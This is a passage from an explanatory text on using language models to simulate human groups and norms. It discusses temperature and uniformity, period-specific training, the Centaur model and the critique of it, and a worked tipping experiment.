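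Such descriptions, often called *identity prompts*, can also make a group look more uniform than it is. One cause is the *temperature*, a setting that determines how strongly a model favours its most likely answers. If $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, the model chooses that answer with probability

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose 60% of a group prefers tea and 40% coffee, and the model has learned these proportions exactly. At a temperature of 1, it chooses tea 60% of the time. This rises to 69% at 0.5 and almost 100% near zero, where the preference for coffee all but disappears. Even at a temperature of 1, a model can exaggerate the majority preference if its training text mostly mentions what is typical of a group. Cross and colleagues list the lack of diversity in models' answers among the limitations of their work.

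Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that agents can model a particular group with some fidelity if the language model's answers for that group reflect what its members believe. A researcher should therefore compare the whole spread of answers with data from the group, since the average can look right even when the variety is wrong. Giving each agent a detailed life story may restore some of the variety, although the same network still interprets every story.

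### The norms of another period

A researcher who wants to simulate an office in 1950 could put the date in the prompt of a current model. But most of the text about 1950 in the model's training data comes from later writers, who knew what happened next. The simulated workers might smoke at their desks, as characters do in period dramas, but discuss women's careers in a way that few people did at the time.

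The alternative is to train a model only on text written by 1950. If weights absorb norms from a community's writing, as the theory holds, this model should follow the norms of 1950 even when its prompt doesn't mention the date. To test this, researchers could keep some etiquette manuals and advice columns from that year out of the training data and see how well the model predicts their advice.

A failure would be hard to interpret, because there is much less text from before 1950 and a model trained on it might be less capable. The model could also turn out too old-fashioned, since a library that ends in 1950 contains much Victorian writing. Using modern examples to teach it conversation could reintroduce present-day manners. Even a successful simulation might not match how many readers behaved at home, because advice columns record what people approved of in print.

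### Training on human choices

Researchers can also change the weights by training a model on what people did. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B into a model called Centaur. They trained only an adapter, which has 0.15% as many weights as the original model. The loss counted only the participants' responses, so Centaur learned to predict what people chose and not how experimenters write instructions.

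Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on these people's choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur typically gave that choice a probability of about 64% ($e^{-0.44}$), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

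Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data. In one, a familiar task about spaceships was retold with magic carpets, and in another, a gambling task had three options where the closest version in the training data had two. Centaur also reproduced some of the variety among people. When it played a two-stage game using its own earlier choices as context, some runs resembled players who plan ahead, some resembled players who repeat rewarded choices, and others mixed the two, as with real players.

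The main limitation for research on norms is the data. The experiments were mostly about learning and decision-making, and the participants were largely from Western, educated and rich countries. Binz and colleagues hope to add more social psychology. Although they change the model's weights, they also hope to describe individual differences in the prompt by including each person's age, personality and social background. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) gives the example of simulating a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits.

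### Does Centaur read the instructions?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on patterns in the data and paid little attention to the task. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and altered the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what participants saw and did.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices.
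- They replaced the instructions with a command to answer "J" every time, whatever the rest of the text said.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, both when it had no instructions and when it had the misleading command. When it had only the sequence of choices, it did so on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand instructions and uses statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. However, all three changes made its predictions worse, so it was making some use of the altered text.

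The sequence of choices best supports their view, because nobody could work out the task from a string of letters. The other two results have a simpler explanation. In one task, participants chose which trees to plant. The record included remarks such as how many points they would have earned by accepting a tree, so a careful reader could work out most of the task from that.

Another problem with the command to answer "J" is that Centaur predicted each choice after seeing the participant's real earlier choices, which were made without the command. Once a participant has pressed another key, the best prediction is that she is not following the command. Centaur was trained to predict people, so ignoring the command could be the right response.

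A fairer test would give Centaur its own previous choices, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) did for other purposes. That record would then contradict the command only if Centaur had already disobeyed it. Researchers could also give the same odd command to human volunteers and compare the results.

The Centaur team did not respond to questions about the critique, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told the site that Liu and Ding had "done enough to shift the burden of proof", though they had not refuted the wider programme.

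Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, three of whom helped create Centaur, come closest to a reply in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026). Citing Liu and Ding, they warn that Centaur's accuracy matters more as experiments move away from its training data, but they also argue that an imperfect simulation can still be useful. They had an automated system invent theories of how people choose between two products, using only Centaur's answers as evidence. On ten experiments with real people, the two resulting theories had average errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two standard theories. Centaur's answers only had to distinguish correctly between competing theories, and the tests on people could reveal whether they did.

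It is also unclear how much of Centaur's success required fine-tuning. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models background information about the two-stage game without training them on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. The result covers only one task, but it suggests that researchers should try a well-informed prompt before training a model.

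Fine-tuning makes most sense when a researcher has plenty of records of a stable habit and wants to reproduce how it varies between people. It is riskier for predicting what people will do under a new rule, because the records predate the rule. If Liu and Ding are even partly right, a model trained heavily on old choices could continue the old pattern after the instructions change.

### A worked example: tipping

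In a simulation of tipping in American restaurants, the general norm of tipping belongs in the weights because most diners have absorbed it, while an individual restaurant's written rule against tipping belongs in the prompt.

The researcher first measures what the model does when the prompt doesn't mention tips. In one scene, Dana has finished a $50 dinner in Chicago, the service was ordinary, and the bill is on the table. The prompt asks what Dana does next, not what she should do. The researcher runs the scene 1,000 times and records every amount, because an average tip of $8 could mean that everyone leaves $8, or that 80% leave $10 and the rest leave nothing. The researcher then changes the wording, the service and the place. If the model has absorbed the norm, Dana should tip less at a coffee counter and usually nothing in Tokyo.

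Next, the researcher adds a notice to the scene: "Please do not tip. We pay our staff a full wage." A second version instead has a notice of the same length about parking, to check whether any extra sentence would change the result. The researcher then removes the tipping notice, which applies the virtual lesion to a single rule.

| Scene | Dana leaves at least 15% |
|---|---|
| No notice | 88% |
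| Notice about parking | 87% |
| Notice against tipping | 22% |
| Notice removed, memories of earlier visits kept | 60% |
| Notice and those memories removed | 88% |

The notice against tipping divides the odds of a tip by 26. The parking notice has no clear effect, since chance alone could move these figures by two or three points. In the fourth row, Dana no longer sees the notice but remembers several dinners at which she left no tip, and these serve as a precedent. When those memories are also removed, she returns to the original rate, as she must if the weights have not changed. A researcher who deleted only the notice might have wrongly concluded that the model had absorbed the rule into its weights.

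The third step is to compare the assistant with its *base model*, the version that has had only pre-training. Base models follow instructions poorly, so both versions should continue the same unfinished story about Dana. If the base model tips in 70% of runs and the assistant in 88%, the later training has roughly tripled the odds of a tip. To find out which version is more realistic, the researcher also needs to compare both rates with receipts from real restaurants.

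If the assistant's tips match the receipts, including how much they vary, the researcher can leave the norm to the weights and use prompts only for house rules. If the base model matches better, it may be the better choice. If neither matches and the researcher has many receipts, they could reasonably fine-tune on some and test on the rest.

The last step is to check whether the model is merely recalling a published result. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether diners tip more when the waiter brings a sweet with the bill, and psychologists have already reported that they do. The model's training data may have included that experiment. In a separate conversation, the researcher can ask the model what such a study would find and whether one has been published. A "no" isn't conclusive, because a model can learn a finding in training without being able to name its source.

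Changing the details is a stronger check. Cross and colleagues replaced the brands, and Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on magic carpets. Here, the waiter could bring a folded paper bird instead of a sweet. If Dana tips more for the sweet but not for the bird, the model may have learned the published result without learning the general habit of returning a kindness. But real diners might also care more about sweets than paper birds, so the researcher would have to try both in a restaurant.
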